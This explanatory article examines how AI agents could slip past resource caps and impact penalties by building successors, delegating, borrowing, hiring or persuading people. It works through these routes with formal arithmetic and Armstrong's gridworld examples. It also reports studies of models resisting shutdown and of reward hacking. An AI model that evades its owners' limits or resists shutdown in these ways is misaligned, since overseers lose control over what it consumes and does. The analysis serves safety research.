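# Subagents, delegation and hired humans as loopholes in resource limits on AI systems

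## What does a resource limit on an AI system count, and what does it miss?

A resource-bounded specification is a formal requirement that an AI system use no more than a stated amount of some resource, such as computing time, money, energy or elapsed time. That amount is the system's budget, or cap. A cap might be 1,000 dollars or 100 compute-hours, where a compute-hour is an hour's work by one standard processor. Developers set caps to keep bills down. Some safety researchers also want caps because they think a system with few resources should have little power to do damage.

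Many AI systems now work as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps and choosing their own actions. An agent can start a second program, pay a contractor, take out a loan or persuade people to help. Each of these adds an indirect resource, meaning one that another party holds or spends in support of the agent's goal. A cap on what the agent itself uses doesn't count indirect resources, so an agent can stay within its budget while the work it started consumes ten times as much. Tax and company law have long dealt with a similar problem, where one party's money is held in another party's name.

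Simple commercial caps are already in use. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in late 2025 in which two of the four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, at a cost of $47,000. To prevent such overruns, the paper proposes a contract that sets a budget b_i for each resource i and requires c_i(t) ≤ b_i at every time t, where c_i(t) is the amount of resource i consumed so far. Its sample contract allows 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), 50 calls to outside services and $5 of external cost.

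### Why a cap looks easier to state than "do no harm"

Caps also appeal to people who want proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. A safety specification states, in that model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. At best the certificate is a formal proof; otherwise it may be a bound on the probability of a violation.

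"Do no harm" is hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the circumstances, and the world model would have to contain them. The specification could instead forbid only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. In some edge cases, people also disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

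A resource cap seems easy to specify, because it only requires a measured quantity to stay within a set limit. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 (no specification) to 7 (everything humans might want, in all contexts). They place hand-written rules for limited properties that are "relatively tractable" to express at level 3. Their examples include a data centre that has to comply with legal compute caps, and AI hardware with a provable time limit or a remote throttle. A system can also satisfy a cap completely. They ask this of any safety specification, because a system that can never fully meet a requirement remains under pressure to keep optimising.

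People usually cap a resource to limit something else, such as a system's total cost or its influence on the world. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about proxies for harm that track actual harm in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against them. Much the same warning applies to resource caps.

### Omohundro's provably limited systems

The idea of proving that an AI system will stay within a resource limit is older than the term "guaranteed safe AI". *Design Principles for a Safe and Beneficial AGI Infrastructure*, the abstract of a 2011 conference talk by Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist then at Omai Systems, described systems with deliberate limits and mathematical guarantees, among them "running only on specified hardware" and "using only specified resources". Omohundro was concerned that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire more resources.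 For example, a robot built to win chess games would have reason to acquire more computers, because they would let it play more and better chess.

Omohundro gave the fullest statement of the remedy two years later, in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013). The paper starts from the medical maxim "First, Do No Harm", then lists narrower properties that early systems should provably have. These systems should run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions, and limit their self-improvement so that it preserves these constraints. He expected this to do much to counter the drives "by eliminating the ability to gain more resources".

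The limits were meant as scaffolding. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013), a post taken from the preprint of the journal article *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, compares them to the wooden form that holds up a stone arch until the arch can stand. In this strategy, provably safe, limited systems help to design more powerful and less limited ones. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extended the approach to artificial general intelligence, and Dalrymple and colleagues took several of their hardware examples from that paper. The world model is still the unfinished part. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents verifiable world models that agents learn for themselves as a vision.

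*Design principles for safe AGI* (Omohundro, 2011), a set of slides, lists five safety properties, the fifth of which is: "Computation initiated by program won't violate these properties". This would cover a program that the limited program starts, but not a loan or a hired translator, because neither is a computation. The 2013 list drops the fifth property, although Omohundro was aware that a system might create other agents. In another post from the same day, he writes that systems can protect themselves by creating "proxy agents which promote their utilities".

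### The subscript

Write the simplest cap as

c_A ≤ B

where A is the agent, c_A is what A itself uses, and B is its budget. B is just a number, and c is a quantity that engineers know how to measure. The difficulty is in the subscript. Someone has to say which processes, accounts and people belong to A, and whatever falls outside that boundary costs A nothing.

An invented case shows how much can fall outside. Agent A must translate an archive of old documents, a job that takes about 1,000 compute-hours. For one accounting period, say a month, A has 100 compute-hours and 1,000 dollars. The ledger, which is the record in which resource use counts against the budget, adds up the compute that runs under A's account and takes the net fall in A's bank balance at the end of the month. Working alone, A can translate about a tenth of the archive. It also has five other routes. (The table leaves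 out the little compute that A needs for writing messages and making arrangements.)

| Route | What A does | What the cap records | What the work really uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building | Spends 10 compute-hours starting a program that runs for 900 compute-hours on outside credits | 10 compute-hours | 910 compute-hours |
| 2. Outsourcing | Pays 500 dollars to another agent, whose operator bears 400 further compute-hours | 500 dollars | 500 dollars and 400 compute-hours |
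| 3. Borrowing | Borrows 5,000 dollars, due after the accounting period, and spends it on the job | 0 dollars | 5,000 dollars, with the debt still to pay |
| 4. Hiring | Hires people for 40 hours at a total of 600 dollars | 600 dollars | 600 dollars and 40 hours of human work |
| 5. Persuading | Persuades volunteers to help without pay | Nothing | 300 hours of human work |

Each route on its own stays within both caps. Outsourcing and hiring together would cost 1,100 dollars and exceed the money cap, unless A had also borrowed.

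The program in route 1 is a successor, meaning that A starts it and it can continue without A. If A also spends its remaining 90 compute-hours on translating, the job reaches its 1,000 compute-hours while the ledger records exactly 100. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in *The subagent problem is really hard* that a limit on computer cycles invites this move. A successor is one kind of subagent, which is any system or person that pursues an agent's goal because of something the agent did. People disagree about where the boundary of that concept lies, and the volunteers in route 5 are close to it.

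Route 2 is delegation, which means passing a task, with or without part of the budget, to another agent or a person. The 400 hours go missing because the price does not cover them; perhaps the operator sells at a flat rate and loses money on large jobs. Had the price covered them, the money ledger would have shown their full cost, and the compute ledger would still have shown zero. Whether that matters depends on why there was a compute cap in the first place. If the owner only wanted to control spending, a fair price is a complete record. If the owner wanted to limit how much computation works on A's goal, the 1,000 dollars are themselves a way round the cap. (When A passes on part of its own budget there is the further risk that the same hour gets spent twice; *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) is among the newest work on that.)

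Hiring is the least suspicious of the five because the ledger records its full price. But the ledger has no column for human effort, and a system can exploit the same gap on a larger scale by persuading people to volunteer. At the 15 dollars an hour that A pays its hired workers, 300 volunteer hours would have cost 4,500 dollars, four and a half times the money budget.

The loan escapes for a different reason, and a formal logic helps to show what it is. Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources*, study statements of the form "the group A has a strategy that secures a result at a cost of at most b, whatever everyone else does". They define the cost of a joint step as a sum over the members of A:

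cost_A(s, σ) = Σ_{a ∈ A} c(s, a, σ_a)

Here s is the current state, σ_a is the action that member a takes, and c is the amount of resources that action uses. Agents outside A also act in the model, but the resources they use don't count toward A's limit b. The list of agents is fixed from the start, so it leaves out any successor that A builds partway through. The logic describes what a group can do with its own resources, and the sum is correct for that purpose. It becomes a loophole only when someone treats it as a limit on everything that works for A.

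In this logic an action may also produce a resource, which counts as negative consumption. In one worked example, an agent with a bound of 3 units takes an action that uses 5, because an earlier action produced 2. If a loan is treated as production, A can borrow 5,000 dollars and spend it without its running total ever rising above zero. But Alechina and colleagues require the running total to stay under the bound at every later point, with no closing date, so repayment would break a cap of 1,000 dollars when it fell due. The loan in the archive example doesn't break the cap because the accounts close before repayment is due. Counting gross payments instead of the net balance would reveal the breach sooner, unless A asked the lender to pay the supplier directly.

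What the simple cap lacks is an attribution rule, a rule that says which indirect resources count as the agent's and how much of them. In the simplest form,

c_A + w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … ≤ B

where x_j is what party j spends on A's goal, in the same unit as B, and the weight w_j, between 0 and 1, is the share of it that the ledger charges to A. Set every weight to zero and the original cap comes back. Set them all to one and A pays for every volunteer's evening, including evenings that the volunteer would have spent on the archive anyway.

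With any weights above zero, most of the ease of stating a cap disappears. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects of the system that are relevant to the specification. For a compute cap on A alone, a model of the data centre will do: who may run what, on which secured hardware. Once the specification mentions x_j, the lender, the contractor and the volunteers become relevant too. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and open to inspection, and suggest that the verifier check a whole set of possible behaviours instead. For route 5 that set would have to include the case in which everyone A writes to says yes. (Critics doubt such guarantees on wider grounds as well.)

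### Caps enforced from outside and caps in the objective

The five routes look different depending on whether the cap is enforced from outside or written into the agent's objective. With an enforced cap, machinery that the agent does not control measures its use of the resource and cuts it off at the limit. This works only under mediation, which means that every use of the resource passes through a checkpoint that records it in the ledger. With a cap in the objective, the designers make limiting use part of the agent's goal, for instance by reducing its reward for anything it uses above B, and no outside meter stops it.

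Ye and Tan enforce a limit with a monitor that checks consumption after each action and halts the agent once it passes the limit. Even for direct use the limit is approximate, because the number of tokens in a call to a language model is known only when the call returns. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had consumed 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. Over 70 programming problems, agents with such a limit used 3,461 tokens on average and agents without one used 34,606, while the fall in the success rate, from 60.0 to 52.9 per cent, was not statistically significant. This suggests that enforced limits reduce use of the resource they count, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hard stop, because the agents with a limit also had half as many rounds of revision and a running display of their remaining budget.

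Showing an agent its budget without enforcing it is a much weaker limit, closer to a cap that the agent keeps for itself. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a documentation page for a feature in several of its Claude models, calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap"; the enforced limit is a separate ceiling on the output of each request. The budget counts what the model sees. In the page's example, the model runs a security audit on a software project, and the budget counts the short command that started the audit and the 2,800 tokens of output that came back. It doesn't count the computing the audit program did in between, and it would also leave out the computing of a program that ran for 900 hours and returned one line.

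Omohundro saw weaknesses in both internal and external constraints. A system interprets a constraint in its own goals through its model of the world, so it may not interpret the constraint as the designers intended. A proof that an external constraint holds depends on the designers' model, and a system with a motive to break the constraint will look for places where that model is wrong. In his example, a virtual machine extracted a secret key from a supposedly separate one through the processor's cache. He therefore wanted both an external proof and a system that "wants" to comply.

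In the archive example, the outside meter and the objective would not be enough even together if both refer to c_A. The meter stops A at 100 compute-hours but has no checkpoint on the account where the successor runs. The objective gives A a reason to keep its own reading low, and starting the successor is a very effective way to do that. Either way, A still has a whole archive to translate and only enough compute for about a tenth of it.

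## Why would an agent that keeps to its budget build or recruit another?

In *The subagent problem is really hard*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong wrote that installing an off switch is trivial and that designers can give a system a motive to let people press it. But if the system has already started other agents to carry on its task, turning it off achieves very little, and its goal gives it no reason to turn the others off too. A limit on computer cycles fails in the same way, because a subagent can pursue the task without being bound by the limit, as long as creating the subagent fits within the permitted cycles.

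The argument carries over to almost any limit on the agent itself. A cap on the agent's energy use doesn't bind a subagent with its own power supply. A cap on its use of negentropy (roughly, the physical order that any machine uses up as it works) doesn't bind a subagent either, and neither does an order to stay inside a certain space. An Oracle, a system that only answers questions, can stay in its sealed computer while it plans an unsealed copy. Armstrong writes that whatever the AI's motivation, creating subagents that share it is "almost always a good idea".

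In symbols, agent A chooses a plan π so as to

maximise E[u(W) | π] subject to c_A(π) ≤ B

where W is the resulting state of the world, u scores how well W meets the goal, and E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. W includes what everyone does, while the constraint covers only A. Let V_0 be the best expected score among plans in which A works alone. Suppose A can start a successor at a cost of k ≤ B, spend the remaining B − k itself, and expect a score of V_1. If V_1 > V_0, no plan in which A works alone is optimal. (The best plan may use a different helper. The inequality only rules out having none.)

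In the archive example, let u be the fraction of the archive that someone has translated by the end of the month. Alone, A gets through a tenth, so V_0 = 0.1. In route 1, the 90 compute-hours that A has left add 0.09, and the successor's 900 hours add 0.9 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Then

V_1 = 0.09 + 0.9p

which exceeds 0.1 once p is above 1/90, or about 1.1 per cent. A would do better to build the successor even if it expected a failure 98 times out of 100.

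A tighter cap hardly changes this. With a budget of 20 compute-hours, A alone could translate a fiftieth of the archive, but the threshold for p would still be 1/90, because it depends only on how much compute the successor takes to start and how much it would contribute. The cap prevents A from starting the successor only if it is below the 10 compute-hours needed to do so. Recruiting people can take even less of the budget. A letter to possible volunteers takes almost none, so a very small chance that someone agrees is enough to justify it.

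### Would a modest goal help?

One might hope that the trouble comes from maximising, and that an agent with a more modest aim would leave the loophole alone. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this offers little protection. His satisficer has a threshold of expected utility. With a target of nine paperclips, for instance, it is content once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. If it can rewrite itself, one easy way to reach the threshold is to become a maximiser, because in general

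E(U, given an agent that maximises U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U)

A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents punish maximisers. Commenters added that a satisficer that can't change its own code could build a maximiser instead, and that this "minion" might keep going after the satisficer was content.

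A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer's expected result meets its target only if it rewrites itself as a maximiser. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, so she would expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets it.

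Other commenters objected that the threshold belongs inside the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. Sally would then gain nothing by holding out for more and would have no reason to rewrite herself. She would also choose nine certain paperclips over a 10^-100 chance of 10^101, whereas Armstrong's satisficer would accept the gamble because its expected value is ten. Armstrong answered that an agent with the threshold inside its utility function is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and he and his main critic agreed that their remaining dispute was about words.

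For a resource cap, it matters more whether the agent can reach the target alone. Either kind of agent needs help if the owner asks for half the archive, but A can manage a twentieth by itself. Even then, a satisficer has no reason to prefer working alone, because using a helper is also good enough and the definition doesn't settle which plan it picks. The later *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes algorithms that make the expectation of some variable equal to a given target. This removes the motive to overshoot, but an agent can still hit the target with or without a helper.

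### What the argument assumes

V_1 exceeds V_0 only if several things are true:

- A's goal is indifferent to who achieves it.
- A can start a helper for no more than B.
- The helper can get resources that the ledger doesn't count.
- The helper works on A's goal reliably enough.
- A chooses plans for their consequences.

An agent may care whether it does the work itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) considers an AI whose goal is to maximise the metal that it bends itself. A copy with the same goal would be a rival for the metal. Salib expects such goals to be common because training usually has to reward a system for what it does. A paperclip AI that got a reward whenever anyone made a paperclip would learn very little. If A's goal were to translate as many pages as possible itself, the successor's 900 hours of work wouldn't count, and A would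 have wasted 10 hours. But the owner presumably wants the archive translated and doesn't mind who does it, so A's goal would already differ from the owner's. The goal also depends on what counts as A, as the cap does, and the two may define A differently. If A's goal counts the work of a copy on another computer as A's own but the ledger doesn't, A again has a reason to make copies that the cap doesn't cover.

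One commenter on Armstrong's 2015 post pointed out that humans have powerful minds but have found it very hard to make subagents. Armstrong replied that people would be considerably better at it if they could copy and modify their brains at will. The commenter then suggested keeping the AI away from its own source code, perhaps with specialised hardware. Armstrong granted that this was possible but called it one more point of failure, because the system might work out its design by watching how it runs, and plenty of tools for building AIs would already exist by the time one had been built. His reply is stronger now that an agent can call an existing language model over the internet, which takes far less work than designing a helper.

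An exact copy may be enough to get around the limit, although Armstrong has in mind a subagent without the original's restriction, which sounds like a redesign. Suppose A's objective contains the rule "I use at most 100 compute-hours", and that in a copy "I" refers to the copy. A uses 10 compute-hours to start each of nine copies, which leaves 10 for its own work. Each copy can use 100, so together they have 900. If outside hardware is available to run them, the archive gets 910 hours of translation while all ten agents obey the rule.

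The plan fails without outside hardware, because every helper would have to use A's 100 compute-hours and starting one would be a waste. Owners have more control over this premise than over the others. They can put all their own machines behind a checkpoint, but they have less control over other people's machines, which an agent with 1,000 dollars can rent. Taking away the money would prevent renting and hiring, but persuading volunteers requires only a way to send messages.

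### Would an agent trust what it builds?

The most developed objection is that an AI would face its own alignment problem: it would have to make sure that the system it builds pursues its goals. The usual case for fearing advanced AI rests on three claims: a very capable system can have any goal, most goals give it reason to seek power and resources, and instilling the intended goal is hard. Salib argues that all three hold when the builder is itself an AI. (He allows that an AI's "reasons" and "fears" may be metaphors; his argument needs only that the system acts as if it had them.)

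In his central example, designers reward a first system, AI1, for making paperclips, and it comes to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. AI1 then trains a more capable AI2 with the same reward. AI2 discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value that instead. AI2 does better on the reward, but it fails by the standard of AI1's own goal and competes with AI1 for metal. AI1 can't simply transfer its goal to AI2, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters in a form that nobody can yet interpret. Researchers have seen training produce this kind of mismatch. One team trained an agent to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were always scarce. When the team moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest.

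According to Salib, whether an AI would hold back also depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning the result. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and aligning the result the hardest. In that case, an AI would see the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. He predicts a plateau at roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Critics reply that developers will have AI systems build better ones regardless. Developers already use their models to help make the next generation, so the pace of progress is weak evidence of what an AI would choose.

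Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had reached a similar conclusion with an economic model in which any agent can take everything from a weaker one. In this model, a paperclip-making AI can gain power only by switching on a second AI that specialises in accumulating power. The specialist would become stronger than the first AI and give nothing back. The first AI would then get no paperclips instead of some, so it leaves the specialist off. The result depends on the assumption that an AI can improve itself only through separate, specialised AIs. Gans says the danger would return if a single system could grow more powerful while keeping its original goal, and he leaves open whether that is possible.

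In the same model, the paperclip AI willingly switches on research specialists, because they don't accumulate power and it can withhold resources from them. A translation program looks much more like a research specialist than a rival for power. Salib, too, is mainly concerned with successors more capable than their makers, while the archive needs only one with more hours. Distrust of powerful successors would therefore lead A to prefer weak, narrow helpers, which are all it needs to get round the cap.

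Salib also discusses gentler forms of self-improvement. He says that running on better hardware might require many visible steps, perhaps even building a semiconductor factory, and that a much faster mind might acquire new goals. A crowd of exact copies might behave quite unlike its members, as corporations and governments do. These are reasonable worries about an attempt to become vastly more capable, but for the archive, A can borrow existing processors, and nine translators need to agree on little more than who takes which pages. A successor that keeps learning would be riskier. In an exchange with critics, Salib noted that once its goals had drifted, it would want to keep the new ones and would resist going back.

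How much distrust would put A off depends on what a disloyal successor could destroy. Suppose it also destroys everything A translates that month. Then V_1 = 0.99p, and building is still worthwhile if p is above about 10 per cent. Now suppose that A expects an archive of the same size in each of the next eleven months, that the outside credits are available only once, and that a disloyal successor would ruin the whole year. Over the year, A would translate 1.2 archives alone or 2.09 with a loyal successor, so p has to be above about 57 per cent. Distrust is therefore a strong deterrent when a disloyal helper could ruin a long future, but a much weaker one when the agent has only a small budget and one month's work to lose.

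*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a stricter agent, a machine that won't activate a second machine unless it can prove that the second will achieve the goal. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The first machine therefore can't prove in general that its own reasoning is sound, or that a similar successor's is. One partial remedy is to let the second machine think but not act. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves in this way, and offers two logics that avoid the problem. These difficulties would hold back an agent that acts only on proof. An agent that weighs probabilities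 needs no proof, and in the simplest version of the archive case it needs only a chance better than 1 in 90.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) predicts that advanced agents will, in most situations, build only subagents over which they keep some control, even when the controls use extra resources, because being able to stop and redirect a subagent makes it more valuable to its maker. If a stop function raised the price of A's successor from 10 compute-hours to 15, the threshold for p would rise only from 1/90 to 1/60. A would then have control over the successor, and the ledger would still omit the successor's 900 hours. Hired people don't share A's goal, but they don't need to, as long as A can check the pages before paying for them.

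### Permitted, attractive or inevitable?

The cap permits the successor regardless of A's characteristics, because c_A excludes the successor's work by definition. The archive arithmetic shows that the loophole is also attractive to an agent that meets the assumptions, often by a wide margin, but not that every capable agent will use it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, identifies a gap in the parallel argument that AI systems will resist shutdown because survival is useful for almost any goal. An agent isn't likely to pursue something just because it is useful for one of its goals, since the agent may have other goals, such as respect for human preferences, that count against pursuing it. In the archive case, u has to represent everything A cares about. If A also cares about the purpose of its owner's limits, and gives that more weight than the extra 0.89 of an archive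 that a reliable successor would bring, A works alone. Armstrong's argument can't establish how much weight a real system would give that purpose. An owner who could rely on the system to give it enough weight would have much less need for a formal cap.

It is also unclear whether trained models maximise anything. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request would shut them down. Three models resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. For GPT-5 and o3, at least, the instruction counted for more than finishing the problems. The experiment tested only shutdown, in models from 2025, so it doesn't show how a model would treat a budget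 when nobody has told it whether helpers count towards it.

An agent can also end up using a helper without choosing its actions by their consequences. Suppose developers train A by rewarding translated pages and penalising c_A. Runs in which A happens to call on outside help will score higher, and training will reinforce whatever led to them. Salib recounts how designers penalised game-playing programs for getting killed, hoping that they would learn to play well. The programs instead found complicated sequences of actions that crashed the game just before they lost.

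## Do penalties for high impact stop an agent from working through a subagent?

Designers can use an impact penalty instead of a resource cap. The penalty reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world or its own power over the world. This looks harder to get round than a cap, since a successor changes the world just as much as the agent would have. But some impact penalties measure only what the agent itself could do, which leaves the same kind of gap as c_A.

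Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the agent a goal of the form

U = u − μR

where u is the ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, R is the impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts against success. They put an upper bound on u but none on R, so that great success could never pay for an enormous impact. Choosing μ is awkward. Designers can start with a value so high that the agent does nothing and then lower it, but one small step may take them straight from a useless agent to a dangerous one.

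### Three measures of impact

Physically, anything an agent does affects almost everything that comes later, so R has to pick out the changes that matter. Armstrong and Levinstein's "twenty billion questions" describes the world by a very long list of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is

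R = max_V |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

V is one possible set of values for the whole list, X means that the AI turned on, ¬X means that it didn't, and P is the AI's estimate of probability. R is therefore the largest difference that the AI turning on makes to the probability of any such set. The hope is that no agent could gain great power without affecting something on the list. The list has to leave out the AI's electricity consumption, which depends on whether the AI is on. It can include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

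Relative reachability looks at which situations the agent could still bring about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as

d = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(reach(s′_t, s) − reach(s_t, s), 0)

where s_t is the current state, s′_t is the baseline state and |S| is the number of possible states s. The function reach(x, s) is close to 1 if the agent can get from x to s quickly, and 0 if it can never get there. Once the agent has broken a vase, it can't reach any state in which the vase is whole, so d goes up. It goes up further with every other vase, because each one puts more states out of reach. The "max" makes d count only losses, so the agent pays nothing for being able to reach more.

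Attainable utility replaces states with a set of test goals, which needn't have anything to do with the agent's task. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise action a in state s by

Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing, and Q_i(s, a) is the best score the agent could expect on test goal i if it took action a now and pursued only goal i afterwards. (The penalty is also scaled, which makes no difference here.) An agent that suddenly becomes better at many different goals has probably gained power, and the absolute value makes it pay for that as well as for losses.

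Penalising gains in ability matters for safety. In one of the small test environments, the agent could disable its off switch. The full version of attainable utility, which penalises both gains and losses, prevented this. A version that penalised only losses didn't, and neither did relative reachability, because an agent that avoids shutdown doesn't become worse at anything.

Relative reachability and attainable utility are indexical measures, meaning they refer to what this particular agent can do, whereas twenty billion questions refers to the state of the world, regardless of who brought it about.

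### Compared with what?

Each measure also compares the actual course of events with an imagined one, called a baseline. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent any change. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, this leads the agent to take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version in which the AI was never turned on. This baseline removes the agent's reason to interfere with the sushi, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Once the agent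 has its reward, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this. It is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, with everything before that unchanged. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it happens, and gains nothing by undoing it.

Comparing only the next state misses delayed effects, though. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both states forward, assuming the agent does nothing from then on, and compare the two futures, which they call inaction rollouts.

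### Armstrong's two buttons

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong tests these designs with an agent A on a grid of squares. A moves one square per turn and can handle objects in the eight squares around it. Three pieces lie next to A, and it can assemble them into a robot, the subagent. The task gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards worth less, so a reward of 1 after n turns is worth γ^n.

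The penalty depends on how well A could get some robot to step on a red button. Let V(s) be the best score A could expect from state s if it dropped its task and pursued only that goal. V is the attainable utility for a single test goal. If A is d turns from the button and has no helper, V is γ^d. A starts 8 turns away.

Under the stepwise baseline, without rollouts, A can escape the penalty completely:

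1. A assembles the robot but leaves off its legs. A could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so V doesn't change and A pays nothing.
2. A programs the robot to do nothing for two turns and after that to do whatever A wants done.
3. A attaches the legs and switches the robot on. The robot will stand still for two turns, so it can neither shorten A's route to the red button nor block it, and V is still the same.
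4. A does nothing for ever. Its actual action is now the same as the imagined one, so the actual state and the baseline state are identical and the penalty is zero, whatever the robot does.

The last step works for any measure, because the difference between two identical states is zero. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong concludes that a subagent gets around even the "twenty billion questions" measure under this baseline.

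Rollouts make the trick harder. If the robot is going to do something after A switches it on, the imagined future in which A then does nothing will include it. From that moment A is in effect under the inaction baseline. (Armstrong also considers rollouts in which A follows some other policy. The robot could then behave well for as long as A followed that policy, and do as it pleased once A did anything else.)

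The inaction baseline compares V with its value at the start, γ^8. For now, suppose that A pays only for gains in power:

penalty = max(0, V(s) − γ^8)

If γ = 0.9, V is 0.43 at the start and 0.90 one step from the red button. A short corridor to the blue button passes right beside the red one, so walking down it would raise A's penalty to 0.47 times the weight the designers chose. If that weight is high enough, A has to stay at least eight squares from the red button. That leaves a winding route that takes 28 turns, which makes the reward worth only about 0.05.

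The robot can use the corridor, so it reaches the blue button in 9 turns. The reward is then worth 0.39, or 0.14 if A first spends ten turns building the robot. Building is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns. Even when the robot is one turn from pressing the red button, V stays at 0.43, because V describes what A could achieve and A is still eight turns from that button. A therefore receives no penalty.

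The red button does nothing and only stands for power. An earlier example, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, gives the subagent real power. A walks along a corridor lined with alcoves, and any robot that enters one can teleport from then on. Robots can reach the red button only by teleporting, so the penalty keeps A two moves from the nearest alcove, and A zigzags down the corridor to keep that distance. If A builds a subagent instead and then does nothing, the subagent can enter an alcove, teleport to the blue button and finish the task. The penalty was meant to stop A from gaining this power, and A itself hasn't gained it. One reader suggested that the trick works because A's penalty is calculated as if A had a different goal but takes the subagent's behaviour as given. Armstrong agreed that this was part of the reason.

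### Why the agent has to give up command

The robot in the corridor lets A avoid the penalty only if it doesn't take orders. Suppose A could shout "go south" as the robot passed the red button, and the robot would obey. A could then have the button pressed within one turn, so V would be 0.90 and A's penalty would be 0.47, the same as if A had walked there itself. To avoid this, A has to fix the robot's program early and make it hard to change.

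The robot is also constrained. If the red button lay in the middle of the corridor, where any robot would have to step on it, V would rise as the robot approached, because A could get the button pressed just by waiting. The robot therefore has to avoid pressing the red button, while A has to avoid being able to press it. Armstrong describes this as attainable utility turning into twenty billion questions. In the teleporter example, the robot can learn to teleport as long as it doesn't teleport to the red button.

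The subagent can even have exactly the same goal as A, penalty included, because the penalty still refers to A. In the archive example, each of the nine copies had its own cap, but here the only limit in a copy's goal is on A. Armstrong points out that one such copy is enough, since it can build any others it needs.

Penalties for losing power are harder to evade through a subagent. Suppose A is now penalized only when V falls below the baseline, the red button is 15 turns away, and the robot needs A's own legs to move. If A gives up its legs, A can no longer reach the button, and V falls from 0.9^15, or about 0.21, to zero. Sending the robot to press the button doesn't help for long, because the button works only once and V is zero afterwards. A can avoid the penalty by keeping command of the robot, since it could still order the robot to the button, but then A really does keep the power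 that the designers wanted it to keep.

Full attainable utility penalises both gains and losses, so A needs just enough command of the robot to avoid either. In Armstrong's version, the robot stays within eight squares of the red button and would go there if A ordered it to, but would take exactly eight turns to arrive. He compares this to a rule about how much cash he has on him, which he could satisfy by spending the cash and carrying a bank card to draw more whenever he wanted.

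His results come to this:

| What the measure limits | Example | Does a subagent neutralise it under the stepwise baseline? | Under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the world, whoever makes them | Twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| The agent's losses of power | Relative reachability | Yes | No |
| The agent's gains in power | Attainable utility | Yes | Mostly |

(Attainable utility also limits losses, but Armstrong judges it by its purpose, which was to keep the agent from becoming powerful.)

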